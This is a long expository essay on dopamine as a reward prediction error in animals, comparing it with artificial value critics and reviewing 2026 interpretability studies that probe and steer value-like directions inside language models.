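The value estimate and the prediction error differ most during the wait between cue and juice, when the estimate is high and rising and the error is 0. A cell that carried the estimate would fire fastest just before the juice, but the dopamine cells didn't. In a simulation by Schultz and colleagues, a cue came on at step 10 and the reward followed at step 60. After training, the error spiked only at step 10, while the value estimate stayed high until the reward.

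The recordings are therefore evidence that somewhere the brain predicts reward, because the dip in firing when the juice doesn't arrive requires a prediction. They don't show how the animal uses that prediction. If an engineer computed TD errors for a value table that was only displayed on a screen, the errors would have the same pattern.

The prediction includes when the reward will come. Hollerman and Schultz (1998), in *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, studied dopamine neurons while monkeys learned which pictures led to juice. When the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons again fired a burst. Their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late, so the brain apparently treated early juice as the expected juice.

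The dopamine signal contains little information about what the reward is. The cells responded the same way to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal learning from this signal alone might learn to approach food when it is thirsty.

One proposal is that animals use the prediction error to choose actions as well as to learn. Under the simplest rule, an animal keeps doing what it is doing while the error is positive and tries something else at random when it isn't. Models using this rule have reproduced how bees forage on flowers with unreliable nectar. The standard actor-critic program uses the error only for learning.

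### Causing an error with light

Recordings of dopamine neurons can't show that dopamine causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning*, using an effect known as blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar water, and a researcher then adds a flashing light, the rat learns little about the light. The sound already predicts the whole reward, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

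Steinberg and colleagues used optogenetics, altering the rats' dopamine cells so that light from an optical fiber made them fire. They triggered the cells just as the sugar water arrived after the sound and the flashing light. In a later test with the flashing light alone, these rats spent more time looking for sugar water than rats whose cells the researchers had triggered between trials. The artificial burst apparently acted as a positive error. For example, if the expected and actual rewards are both 1 and the burst adds 0.5, the error becomes 0.5 instead of 0, and the new cue gets some of the credit.

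In other rats, the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or withheld it. Triggering the cells when the reward was due made the rats' response to the cue fade more slowly. This also fits the teaching-signal view, because the burst would cancel part of a negative error. But a burst that made the reward better would have similar effects, so the experiments are stronger evidence that dopamine can cause learning than that it carries exactly the TD error.

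### Wanting without liking or learning

The psychologist Kent Berridge has long defended a different account. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) argue that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", but is not needed for pleasure or for learning about rewards. They also call incentive salience "wanting", in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered desire. A smell of baking that suddenly makes a passerby hungry has incentive salience, even if she had planned to skip lunch.

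Researchers measure pleasure, or "liking", in animals by filming their faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge and Robinson destroyed up to 99% of the dopamine in parts of rats' brains. The rats still reacted normally to tastes, and could still learn that a once pleasant taste had become unpleasant. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* attributes liking to smaller and more fragile brain systems that don't depend on dopamine. Berridge and Robinson think drug addiction greatly amplifies wanting, so a person can crave a drug more while enjoying it no more than before.

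If dopamine affected only learning, raising it would change behavior only through learning. Cagniard and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Mice with Chronically Elevated Dopamine Exhibit Enhanced Motivation, but not Learning, for a Food Reward*. The mice had a mutation that left them with about 10% of the normal amount of the protein that clears dopamine after release, which raised dopamine outside their cells by about 70%. They worked harder for food than ordinary mice but did not learn any faster which cues and actions led to it.

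The evidence from these mice isn't entirely consistent. In an earlier experiment, Peciña and colleagues (2003) had them run down a runway for a sweet reward. The mutants set off sooner and paused less often than normal mice, but they also needed fewer trials to learn the task. A more eager mouse may start reaching the goal reliably after fewer trials without learning any faster, so the runway doesn't cleanly separate motivation from learning. The mutants' facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of normal mice.

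Hamid and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic dopamine signals the value of work*, found that the two accounts can't be reconciled simply by linking background dopamine levels to effort and brief bursts to learning. Their rats chose between two options whose chances of reward kept changing. From minute to minute, dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, rose and fell with the rate of reward. From second to second, it tracked an estimate of discounted future reward rather than a prediction error. Artificially changing dopamine immediately changed the rats' willingness to work. It also changed how likely they were to repeat the choice they had just made.

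Mohebi and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, compared the firing of dopamine cells with the release of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens during the same task. Cues that signaled reward increased both. But release also varied with the rats' expectation of reward, while firing did not. They concluded that bursts of firing promote learning, and that local control of release in the nucleus accumbens drives motivation.

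On their account, the classic recordings describe the cells' firing correctly, but the dopamine that reaches other cells also carries something like the value estimate. Kim and colleagues (2020) disagree in *A Unified Framework for Dopamine Signals across Timescales*. They put mice in a virtual corridor and sometimes moved them suddenly closer to the reward. A value signal should jump and stay high after the move, while an error signal should spike and then fall. Both the cells' firing and the release of dopamine showed the spike, and they concluded that a slow rise in dopamine on the way to a reward is also a series of errors. The two groups used different tasks, and whether release ever carries value is still unsettled. The evidence that dopamine can affect effort immediately doesn't depend on whether it does.

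### Pressing for food the rat refuses

Psychologists have long used outcome devaluation to test whether an animal's action responds to a change in the value of the action's outcome. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The researcher then gives the rat pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that makes it ill, until it refuses to eat them. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing produces no pellets. Withholding the pellets makes this a correction test, because a rat that tasted one at this stage could learn directly that pressing had become worthless.

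Rats with little training press less after the pellets are devalued, as one would expect if they pressed to get pellets. In a 1982 study by Christopher Adams, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but rats that had earned 500 did not. *Stimulus control of habits* reports a clear case of this insensitivity. Rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed as often as rats with no such aversion, and they still chose the correct lever of two for each signal. Once pressing delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others.

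A cached value would behave this way. Suppose the rat's stored value for pressing is 1, and a pellet is now worth −1 because the rat finds it disgusting. The illness doesn't change the stored value, because it happened away from the lever. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first pellet after a press lowers the stored value to 0, and the second lowers it to −0.5.

But an actor that had lost its critic would also keep pressing when no pellets came, even though it had no estimate of what pressing is worth. The test shows that the rat's pressing doesn't depend on its current attitude to the pellets, but it doesn't show whether a cached value or a mere habit causes the pressing. It is also evidence against explaining the pressing as a desire for pellets, since the rat won't eat them.

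When a food becomes less valuable to an animal, one of its actions to get that food can decrease while another doesn't. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, devaluing the food left rats' lever pressing unchanged but reduced their visits to the food tray. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describes rats that had to perform two actions in a row to get a pellet. When they were full, they performed the first action as often as hungry rats did, but the second much less. They reduced the first action only after they had eaten some of the pellets while full.

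The amount of training does not reliably predict whether a habit will form. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the appearance of the lever started each trial, rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but soon became insensitive to it. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol after drinking their fill, despite at least 100 training sessions. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* attributes one effect of long training to the rats' greater experience of eating the pellets while hungry.

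The evidence from people is weaker. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes earlier devaluation results as inconsistent. It also reports three experiments in which pressing a key began to make a reward less likely, and participants with three days of extra training slowed their pressing just as much as the others. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that a procedure that doesn't devalue the outcome enough can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, because someone who still quite likes the food has a reason to keep working for it.

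### The lever that predicted salt

Devaluation turns a good outcome bad. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) did the reverse with 12 rats. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall came before a squirt of sugar solution, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

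After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that create a strong appetite for salt. As far as the researchers knew, these rats had never been short of salt. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active or more interested in levers.

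The rats did not taste the salt solution again until later that day, when their faces showed that they now liked it. Several days after that, when their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, again before they had tasted the strong solution in that state.

A cached value can't explain the first approach. Suppose each squirt was worth −1 and the learning rate is 0.1. After 50 pairings, the stored value of the lever is −0.995. If the same squirt is now worth +1, the rat would have to taste it seven times before the stored value rose above 0, but the rats approached the lever before tasting the squirt again.

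This is a positive result on the correction test, but for an unusual kind of fact. The rats' response to the lever changed when their need for salt changed, even though they received no new information about the lever or the solution.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* gave earlier evidence of such a switch. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another. When neither compartment contained liquid, salt-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and other rats preferred the water compartment. These preferences reversed when the two groups' needs were swapped. Robinson and Berridge later showed that the switch can also overcome strong disgust, and that the cue itself becomes attractive. Their rats chewed the metal lever, even though this did nothing to relieve their salt shortage.

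### What had the rats stored?

Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the lever must have led the rats to predict saltiness in particular. If the rats had predicted only "something bad", they would have had no reason to treat the salt lever differently when they needed salt. The rats then evaluated saltiness according to their current bodily state. Dayan and Berridge call this model-based because it uses knowledge of which outcome follows the cue, as a planner does. But an ordinary planner that relied on remembered values would also have failed, because the rats' only memories of intense salt were unpleasant.

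Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, in which the body's state enters as a factor κ (kappa). Leaving out later rewards, the pull of a cue is

pull = r + log κ,

where r is the learned value. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull equals the learned value. If r is −1 and the need for salt raises κ to 7.4, the natural logarithm is about 2 and the pull becomes +1. Multiplying r by κ would instead give −7.4 and make the lever more repulsive. The formula still needs to be told which cues κ applies to. If it applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

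In *incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes applies his account of separate learned predictors to the salt experiment. He argues that the lever triggers the same prediction of salt whether or not the rat needs any, and that inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make the prospect attractive or unattractive. He objects to calling this model-based, because that would group an inborn rule such as "if short of salt, approach salt" with planning that uses a learned model of the world.

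Both explanations separate belief from desire, much as successor features do. The rat's stored prediction of salt stays the same, but its body's need for salt reverses how that prediction affects it.

Byrnes also has to explain why animals sometimes fail to make such a switch. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were thirsty instead, they favored the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that predictions of bodily events, such as tasting salt, fade quickly with delay and distraction. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, but the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap.

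Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon, and felt nauseous only when he got close enough to see it. On Byrnes's account, he headed for the stall because his general estimate of the plan was still favorable, and a prediction of nausea overrode that estimate when the fruit was in front of him.

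Dayan and Berridge offer another possible reason for such failures, which they call defocusing. With long training, an animal's prediction may become less specific, from "watermelon" to "something juicy and pleasant". An illness linked to watermelon then wouldn't affect the prediction. If they are right, some overtrained rats that seem to rely on cached values may instead be predicting an outcome, but too vaguely for devaluation to affect the prediction.

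Another explanation of the salt result, which Byrnes considers less likely, is that the rats could have learned from experience that salt is good when they need it, and applied this to a much stronger solution. They may sometimes have been slightly short of salt as they grew up, and their ordinary food was probably a little salty. To rule this explanation out, researchers would have to control the rats' salt intake from birth.

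### Does the salt result refute the prediction-error account?

Robinson and Berridge present their result as evidence against theories in which a cue's power to motivate comes only from past rewards. In other rats, they measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active brain cells. When rats that needed salt saw the salt lever, Fos in a region with many dopamine cells was more than four times as high as in rats in a normal state. If dopamine reflected an error computed from the old cached value, the lever should have made dopamine dip.

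Fos accumulates too slowly to distinguish a burst from a general rise in activity, so this evidence is at best suggestive. The result also fits the prediction-error account if the value estimate used in the error isn't purely cached. Years before the experiment, Dayan had proposed a model in which the dopamine error uses two estimates, one from ordinary TD learning and one from an inborn evaluator that responds to the body's needs. If the lever's value were recomputed as +1, its appearance would produce a positive error. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* similarly concludes, from experiments on hungry and sated rats, that both cached and model-based values govern dopamine release.

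Jeong and colleagues (2022) pose a more direct challenge in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, arguing that dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward by looking backward from it. Suppose a bell rings 20 times, juice follows 10 of the rings, and juice never comes without a bell. An animal looking forward from the bell would expect juice half the time, while one looking backward from the juice would find a bell every time. Their model, which learns from the backward relation, fit dopamine release in mice better than the prediction-error model in a series of tests where the two disagree. For example, when mice received drops of sugar solution at random times, their dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. Under a simple prediction-error model, the response would stay the same or shrink as the mice came to expect sugar.

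Qian and colleagues (2025) replied in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairs of cue and reward. The dopamine response to the original cue shrank when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a different cue signaled them. A TD model with a suitable representation of the time between trials reproduced this difference, which the backward-looking model failed to predict. Unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting, so the cue adds less to it. In the juice example, raising the estimate just before the light from 0 to 0.4 would reduce the error at the light from 0.73 to 0.33.

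A theory is hard to refute if researchers can choose its representation after seeing the data. Qian and colleagues partly addressed this problem by showing that neural networks trained with TD learning developed a similar representation on their own.

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Jeong, found that mice that received a reward about every ten minutes needed roughly a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward as mice that received one every minute. Both groups therefore learned in about the same total time. This is a further difficulty for TD learning, because a TD learner with a fixed learning rate improves by the same amount per pairing regardless of the gap between rewards. A defender could let the learning rate rise with the gap, but would then have to explain what sets that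 rate.

In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) accept the reward prediction error and add a second kind, the action prediction error. Mice heard a sound and had to go left or right. In the tail of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, the dopamine signal depended on how unexpected the movement was, regardless of the reward that followed. For example, if a mouse goes left after a certain sound 80% of the time, going left after that sound again gives an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Learning from this error strengthens whatever the mouse usually does. The mouse can't use it to learn which action earns a reward, but it can stabilize a choice the mouse has already learned from reward.

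This could explain why overtrained rats keep pressing the lever after the pellets are devalued, without assuming a cached value. On this account, reward teaches the rat to press, repetition makes pressing automatic, and the resulting habit contains no estimate of what the pellets are worth. The experiment used mice and sounds, so it doesn't show that rats' lever pressing works this way, but it makes the bare-habit reading of devaluation more plausible.

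### How far the comparison with artificial critics goes

Dopamine and an artificial critic are most alike in their role in learning. In both cases, a surprise changes later behavior, and an expected reward changes little. But changing a rat's dopamine can also immediately change its willingness to work. Rats with severe dopamine loss may starve surrounded by food, although their facial reactions show that they still like it. Deleting an artificial critic after training has no such effect, so evidence that dopamine produces wanting is not evidence that an artificial critic does.

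The match between dopamine cells' firing and the prediction error also doesn't show that an artificial value function can't motivate. We can't tell from the firing how an animal uses the estimate behind the error, and a Q-learning agent uses its estimates to choose every move. The mice with raised dopamine seem to want food more without learning more, which is a problem for Schroeder's theory of desire because it relies on the learning signal.

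Animals also differ from artificial agents in where reward comes from. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield point out that a game-playing agent receives its score through a dedicated channel, while an animal senses a taste or warmth and has to work out its worth. One theory they discuss defines reward as movement toward a desired internal state. Suppose an animal's ideal water level is 10. At a level of 6, a drink that adds 1 reduces the shortfall from 4 to 3, for a reward of 1. At 10, the same drink takes the animal 1 past its ideal, for a reward of −1. They extend the idea to goals such as financial security, though hunger and thirst are easier to measure.

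An artificial critic could receive the body's salt level as an input, but as Dayan notes, this would affect its estimates only through learning. If the critic had never encountered low salt during training, the TD rule would not make it rate the salt lever correctly the first time. A neural network might happen to generalize in the right direction, but changing the lever's estimated value reliably would require something like successor features with weights that change with the body's needs.

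In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes suggests that his version of this arrangement could be useful in AI because a supervisor could change the agent's motivation immediately by changing the function that combines the forecasts. With an ordinary value function, the supervisor would have to change the reward and wait for the agent to learn from it. Byrnes doesn't have a detailed plan for choosing the forecasts.

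## Value estimates inside language models

A language model that never had a critic may still estimate how well its answer is going. The network that writes the answer would contain this estimate, so it would remain in the finished model. Researchers can read and change the numbers inside a language model much more precisely than neuroscientists can control a rat's dopamine. In five 2026 studies, researchers found numbers that resemble value estimates and changed them to see what the model would do.

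### Probing and steering

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer.

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from these activations, such as whether the model's answer will be correct. A simpler method compares average activations. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (4, 5) when the model was solving a problem successfully and (1, 1) when it was failing. The difference, (3, 4), is a direction. To measure an activation along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers, add the results and divide by the direction's length, which is 5. The successful average gives (4 × 3 + 5 × 4) ÷ 5 = 6.4, and the failing average gives 1.4. A new activation of (2, 1) gives 2, which is closer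 to the failing average, so the model is probably failing.

If a probe accurately predicts reward from a language model's activations, that shows the activations contain information about reward, but not that the model uses it. The probe can also produce a forecast that the model itself never makes, just as a doctor can use blood pressure to help predict how long a patient will live even though the patient's arteries contain no such prediction.

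Steering is one way to run the action test. To raise the reading of (2, 1) by 5, researchers add (3, 4) to it while the model is running. The later layers then receive (5, 5), which has a reading of 7. Researchers usually repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size, because any large enough change disrupts a model.

Researchers can also set some of a model's internal activations to zero to test whether the model works without them. Steering and removal can give different answers, because steering activations can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally rely on them.

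### Neurons that predict a correct answer

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) used temporal-difference (TD) learning to train a probe to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the true value at any point was the model's chance of success if it continued from there. The researchers cite the known link between an ideal policy's probabilities and its action values only as motivation for looking for value information in the model.

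Xu and colleagues then removed most of the probe's inputs, keeping the ones it weighted most heavily. The probe predicted success about as well as before with less than 1% of a layer's numbers. It made these predictions before the model had written any of its answer. They call the remaining numbers "value neurons".

To test whether the model needed these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time and gave the model MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of neurons, chosen either at random or because Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks, rated them most important. The intact model solved 75.2% of the problems.

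| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

The damage varied by task. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered the model's score by 40.2 percentage points on grade-school math problems and by 16 points on science questions. Its score rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3 points on another.

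These effects are large, but the drop in accuracy doesn't show what the neurons do. The model would get more problems wrong if it stopped aiming at correct answers, but also if it still aimed at them and could no longer estimate whether its solution was working. Setting the neurons to zero also may not lower the value estimate. If their activations normally vary around some other number, zero could stand for a high value, a low value or nothing at all.

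The neurons may also encode something other than value. A probe that predicts success on math problems could rely on how hard the problem is or which techniques it requires, and a model without that information would do worse at math. The unchanged factual recall doesn't rule this out, because recall takes fewer steps. If the damage lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 98%, the model would still answer nearly every one-step question, but its success on 50-step problems would fall from 78% to 36%.

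Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and name two confounds. A probe trained on different attempts might pick different neurons. The value neurons might also overlap with those that have the largest activations, and zeroing very large activations could disrupt a model whatever they represent.

The same researchers found neurons that track the TD error. They named them "dopamine neurons" because their activity rose at unexpected progress and fell at mistakes. To estimate the chance of success after every paragraph, they had the model finish each partial solution many times. For example, if 3 of 10 attempts succeed when started before a paragraph and 9 of 10 when started after it, the error is 0.6 with no discounting. When they zeroed value neurons in earlier layers, the dopamine neurons no longer predicted the errors.

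The comparison with dopamine applies only to the pattern of activity. An artificial burst of dopamine taught rats about a new cue, whereas the model's parameters don't change while it writes an answer. Xu and colleagues did use the model's dopamine neurons to guide a search through possible solutions, but the neurons' readings help determine which steps the system keeps only because engineers added that search.

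### A sense of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether the model's current approach will achieve its goal. They used 300 invented conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash. The user replies only +1 or −1, and at some point the player discovers the requirement.

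The player writes the next paragraph knowing what to do. The researchers ran that paragraph through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it. They call the resulting direction the value axis. The axis also separated text before success from text after it for 25 requirements that they had not used to build it.

The axis tracks confidence in other settings. On problems from AIME, a high-school math competition, readings were higher when the model wrote that its answer was correct than when it wrote that its answer was incorrect. They dropped sharply just before the model backtracked with words like "Wait" or "Actually". Readings were also usually higher for working code than for the same code with bugs or scrambled lines.

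The comparison of programs is relevant to the correction test because nobody had graded the code. The reading on the value axis fell in response to evidence of failure in the text alone. The corridor table couldn't lower its estimate when the agent saw through the window that the pizza was gone. In this respect, the value axis works more like a forecast that uses the information available to the model.

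The value estimate also affects the model's behavior. When Jiang and colleagues used steering to raise it, the model backtracked less, was more likely to judge its partial solutions correct, and wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. When they lowered it, the model expressed more self-doubt and explained its code at length.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word, such as "keyboard", from lists of four or five. After training, the model picked the word in 88% of trials, up from 27%. The word had the highest reading of any option, once it appeared in the model's answer, in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%.

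Training a preference raised the preferred word's value, as we would expect if the axis represented desire. But if the model picked words by their position on the axis, it should usually pick the word with the highest value, and after training it did so in only about a third of trials.

The training also affected how the models wrote code. When the researchers asked a model to use a word it had been trained to prefer, such as "keyboard", in the names of a program's functions and variables, it wrote fewer comments, as it did when they steered the axis upward. Models trained to avoid a word wrote more comments when they used it. Using a particular word in names doesn't make a program any more likely to work, so the model's confidence was misplaced.

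### Raising the value of an option

The most direct test is to raise an option's value and see whether the model chooses it more often. In a Q-learning agent, a large enough increase always has this effect. Jiang and colleagues tried this with the original Qwen3-8B by steering its activations along the value axis at one word in the user's list. Without steering, the model picked the word about 38% of the time. Steering didn't increase this rate, and strong steering in either direction reduced it.

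A second direction, called the boundary axis, compares the paragraph after the player's first +1, when the user first approved, with the paragraph that earned it. Raising an option along this axis increased its selection rate from 37.7% to 44.1%. The model's choice can therefore respond to changes at that place in the text, which makes the failure of the value axis more informative.

DPO training also affected the two axes differently. In ten of the trained models, the researchers measured how often the preferred word ranked highest on the value axis. In the user's list, it did so in 19.3% of trials before training and 20.2% after. In the model's own answer, the figure rose from 24.1% to 35.9%. The figure for the boundary axis rose in both places. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing, while the boundary axis represents something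 more like how good an option is.

This result is strong evidence against calling the value axis a desire for the option. The axis passes the action test for persisting but fails it for choosing between options. Similarly, making a driver more confident in her route makes her less likely to stop and check the map, but doesn't change where she wants to go. The axis resembles the robot's collision prediction, which triggered a turn once it passed a threshold but never ranked destinations.

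The evidence is limited because the researchers studied steering in only one small model, and the axis may not represent value at all for a word in someone else's message. If it doesn't, raising the reading there might not change the model's estimate of the option's value. The experiment shows that this direction doesn't make an option attractive, but other directions might.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in a model's activations that affects which tasks it chooses. They repeatedly had a model choose between two tasks, scored each task from these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from activations. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, they then shifted the activations for one task in the prompt along the probe's direction and those for the other task the opposite way. The model chose a given task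 between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on which way and how strongly they shifted its activations.

The probe's scores also changed with the model's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues put "you adore cheese" in the prompt, tasks about cheese scored higher, and the probe closely predicted the resulting changes in choice. The model had received no reward for choosing cheese. Like the rats' response to the salt lever, the scores changed with a preference that had not been learned from new experience.

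But Gemma apparently has other ways of choosing that don't depend on this direction. Steering along it changes Gemma's choices, but Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosopher's review of such experiments, points out that removing it left the model's ordinary choices nearly unchanged, and that steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The contrast with the value axis is uncertain because the two experiments used different models.

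### A scale that existed before the maze

Jiang and colleagues built their axis from conversations that mention success and failure. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied the effects of reward without such associations. They used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji. One emoji, called Gold, earned a positive reward, and another, called Mold, earned a negative one. The remaining tiles, called Path, gave a very small penalty per step. The models never saw the words "Gold" or "Mold". The researchers chose emoji with no obvious good or bad meaning, and got the same effects when they swapped which ones earned the rewards.

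At each turn, the model read which tiles lay next to it and answered with a single letter for north, east, south or west. After training, the researchers averaged its activations for moves that ended on Mold and subtracted the average for other moves. They did the same for Gold. The two resulting directions were nearly opposite, so they roughly form the two ends of one scale. The researchers call this scale a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

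Steering along the scale also changed the models' behavior outside the maze. Steering toward Mold made them describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests and express less confidence in their answers. On math problems, it made them correct themselves repeatedly without settling on an answer. Steering toward Gold had the opposite effects. The readings also tracked success on ordinary tasks, and were higher after correct answers to math questions than after wrong ones.

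Steering with the same directions also worked on models that had not been trained in the maze, including some trained only on ordinary text. Han and colleagues conclude that the models already had the scale before reinforcement learning, and that training in the maze taught them where the two emoji belong on it. DPO may have done something similar when it raised the reading for "keyboard". Both cases resemble Byrnes's picture of learning, in which reward attaches value to particular things in the world.

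However, most of the effects remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and gives it no reward. If a model trained this way represents Gold and Mold much as one trained with reinforcement learning does, the scale probably has more to do with succeeding or failing at the task than with reward. This is the study's closest approximation to the object test, since the researchers didn't offer a trained model a choice between reward and Gold.

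Williams doubts that the axis guides choices the way a desire would. He notes that the researchers report no separate values for the available options, such as one for going north and another for going east. They took readings when the model named its move or just after it learned whether an answer was right. A number read at either point may reflect a result instead of helping to cause it. The number also isn't the signal that trained the model, because the training program applied the reward to the parameters from outside.

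He grants that backtracking could be a simple choice between persisting and switching, in which the model switches when the reading falls below some level. This matches the evidence on the value axis, and Jiang and colleagues note that the two sets of effects are similar. But Han and colleagues measured backtracking only on math problems. In the maze, a model couldn't retrace its steps because each tile turned into Mold after a visit.

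Someone can also keep track of how well things are going without caring much about it. Williams's example is a cool-headed chess player, who may follow her chances of winning throughout a game without feeling much pleasure or displeasure. She presumably wants to win, but her estimate of her chances isn't what makes her want to, and she would have the same estimate if she were watching two strangers play.

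### Meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested choice directly. They derived a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, from activations on short first-person passages. Half the passages were about pleasant states such as contentment and relief, and half were about unpleasant states such as dread and frustration. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the unpleasant passages from the average for the pleasant ones, and removed patterns that are common in neutral text.

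They then told a model that it was in a place with a meaningless name, such as Zone K7, and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited two zones six times each, and the researchers steered it toward pleasant or unpleasant states during its visits to one of them. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

The model tended to choose the zone where the researchers had steered it in the pleasant direction. This is unsurprising because steering also changed what the model wrote. One model described a zone as "downright terrifying" under negative steering, and that description was still in the conversation when the model chose between zones. Anyone who read it might prefer the other zone.

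To separate the words from the hidden state, Berg and Kaiser used the cache, where a language model keeps the results of its earlier calculations so that it doesn't have to repeat them. They had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the finished text through the model again to rebuild the cache, and steered only during the passages about one zone. This changed the cache without changing the text.

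The researchers measured preference as the log probability of naming the steered zone minus the log probability of naming the other. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 0.41, and equal probabilities give 0. This difference rose as the hidden steering became more positive in five of seven models, the exceptions being Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would prefer to avoid, so steering had not simply made one name more likely. Steering along random directions, or along directions for unrelated contrasts such as indoors and outdoors, had much smaller effects.

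The action test is therefore positive, this time for a choice between options. The text gave the models no reason to prefer either zone, but most of them chose based on a difference that existed only in their stored activations.

Berg and Kaiser also traced when this behavior appears, using versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at successive stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It emerged mainly during DPO. The direction hardly changed from one version to the next.

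The Critterbot could predict light long before the researchers let a light-seeking demon control its wheels. Similarly, the language model could represent pleasant and unpleasant states before preference training, which apparently connected that representation to its choices. A researcher who only read the direction would have found nearly the same thing before and after the training.

### Whose state is it?

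The model might want to return to a state it found pleasant, as an animal returns to a place where it received a drug, or it might only have come to believe that one zone is nice. To test which was true, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones, but the model still had to choose a zone for itself.

Steering during Maya's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during the model's own visits. The ratio between the two effects was 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models tested. Steering also moved the models' predictions about which zone would appeal to Sam, who had never been to either, at least as much as it moved their own preferences.

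When the model and Maya both visited the zones in the same conversation, the model's choice depended somewhat more on its own visits, and its prediction of Maya's choice depended more on hers. But Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steered state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which affects both the model's own choice and its predictions of other people's choices. A restaurant review can similarly influence both our own plans and our guess about where a friend would like to eat.

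*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) identified directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams reports that the model used the same directions for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. A representation of fear that applies equally well to anyone in a story is useful for predicting text, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a fear of its own.

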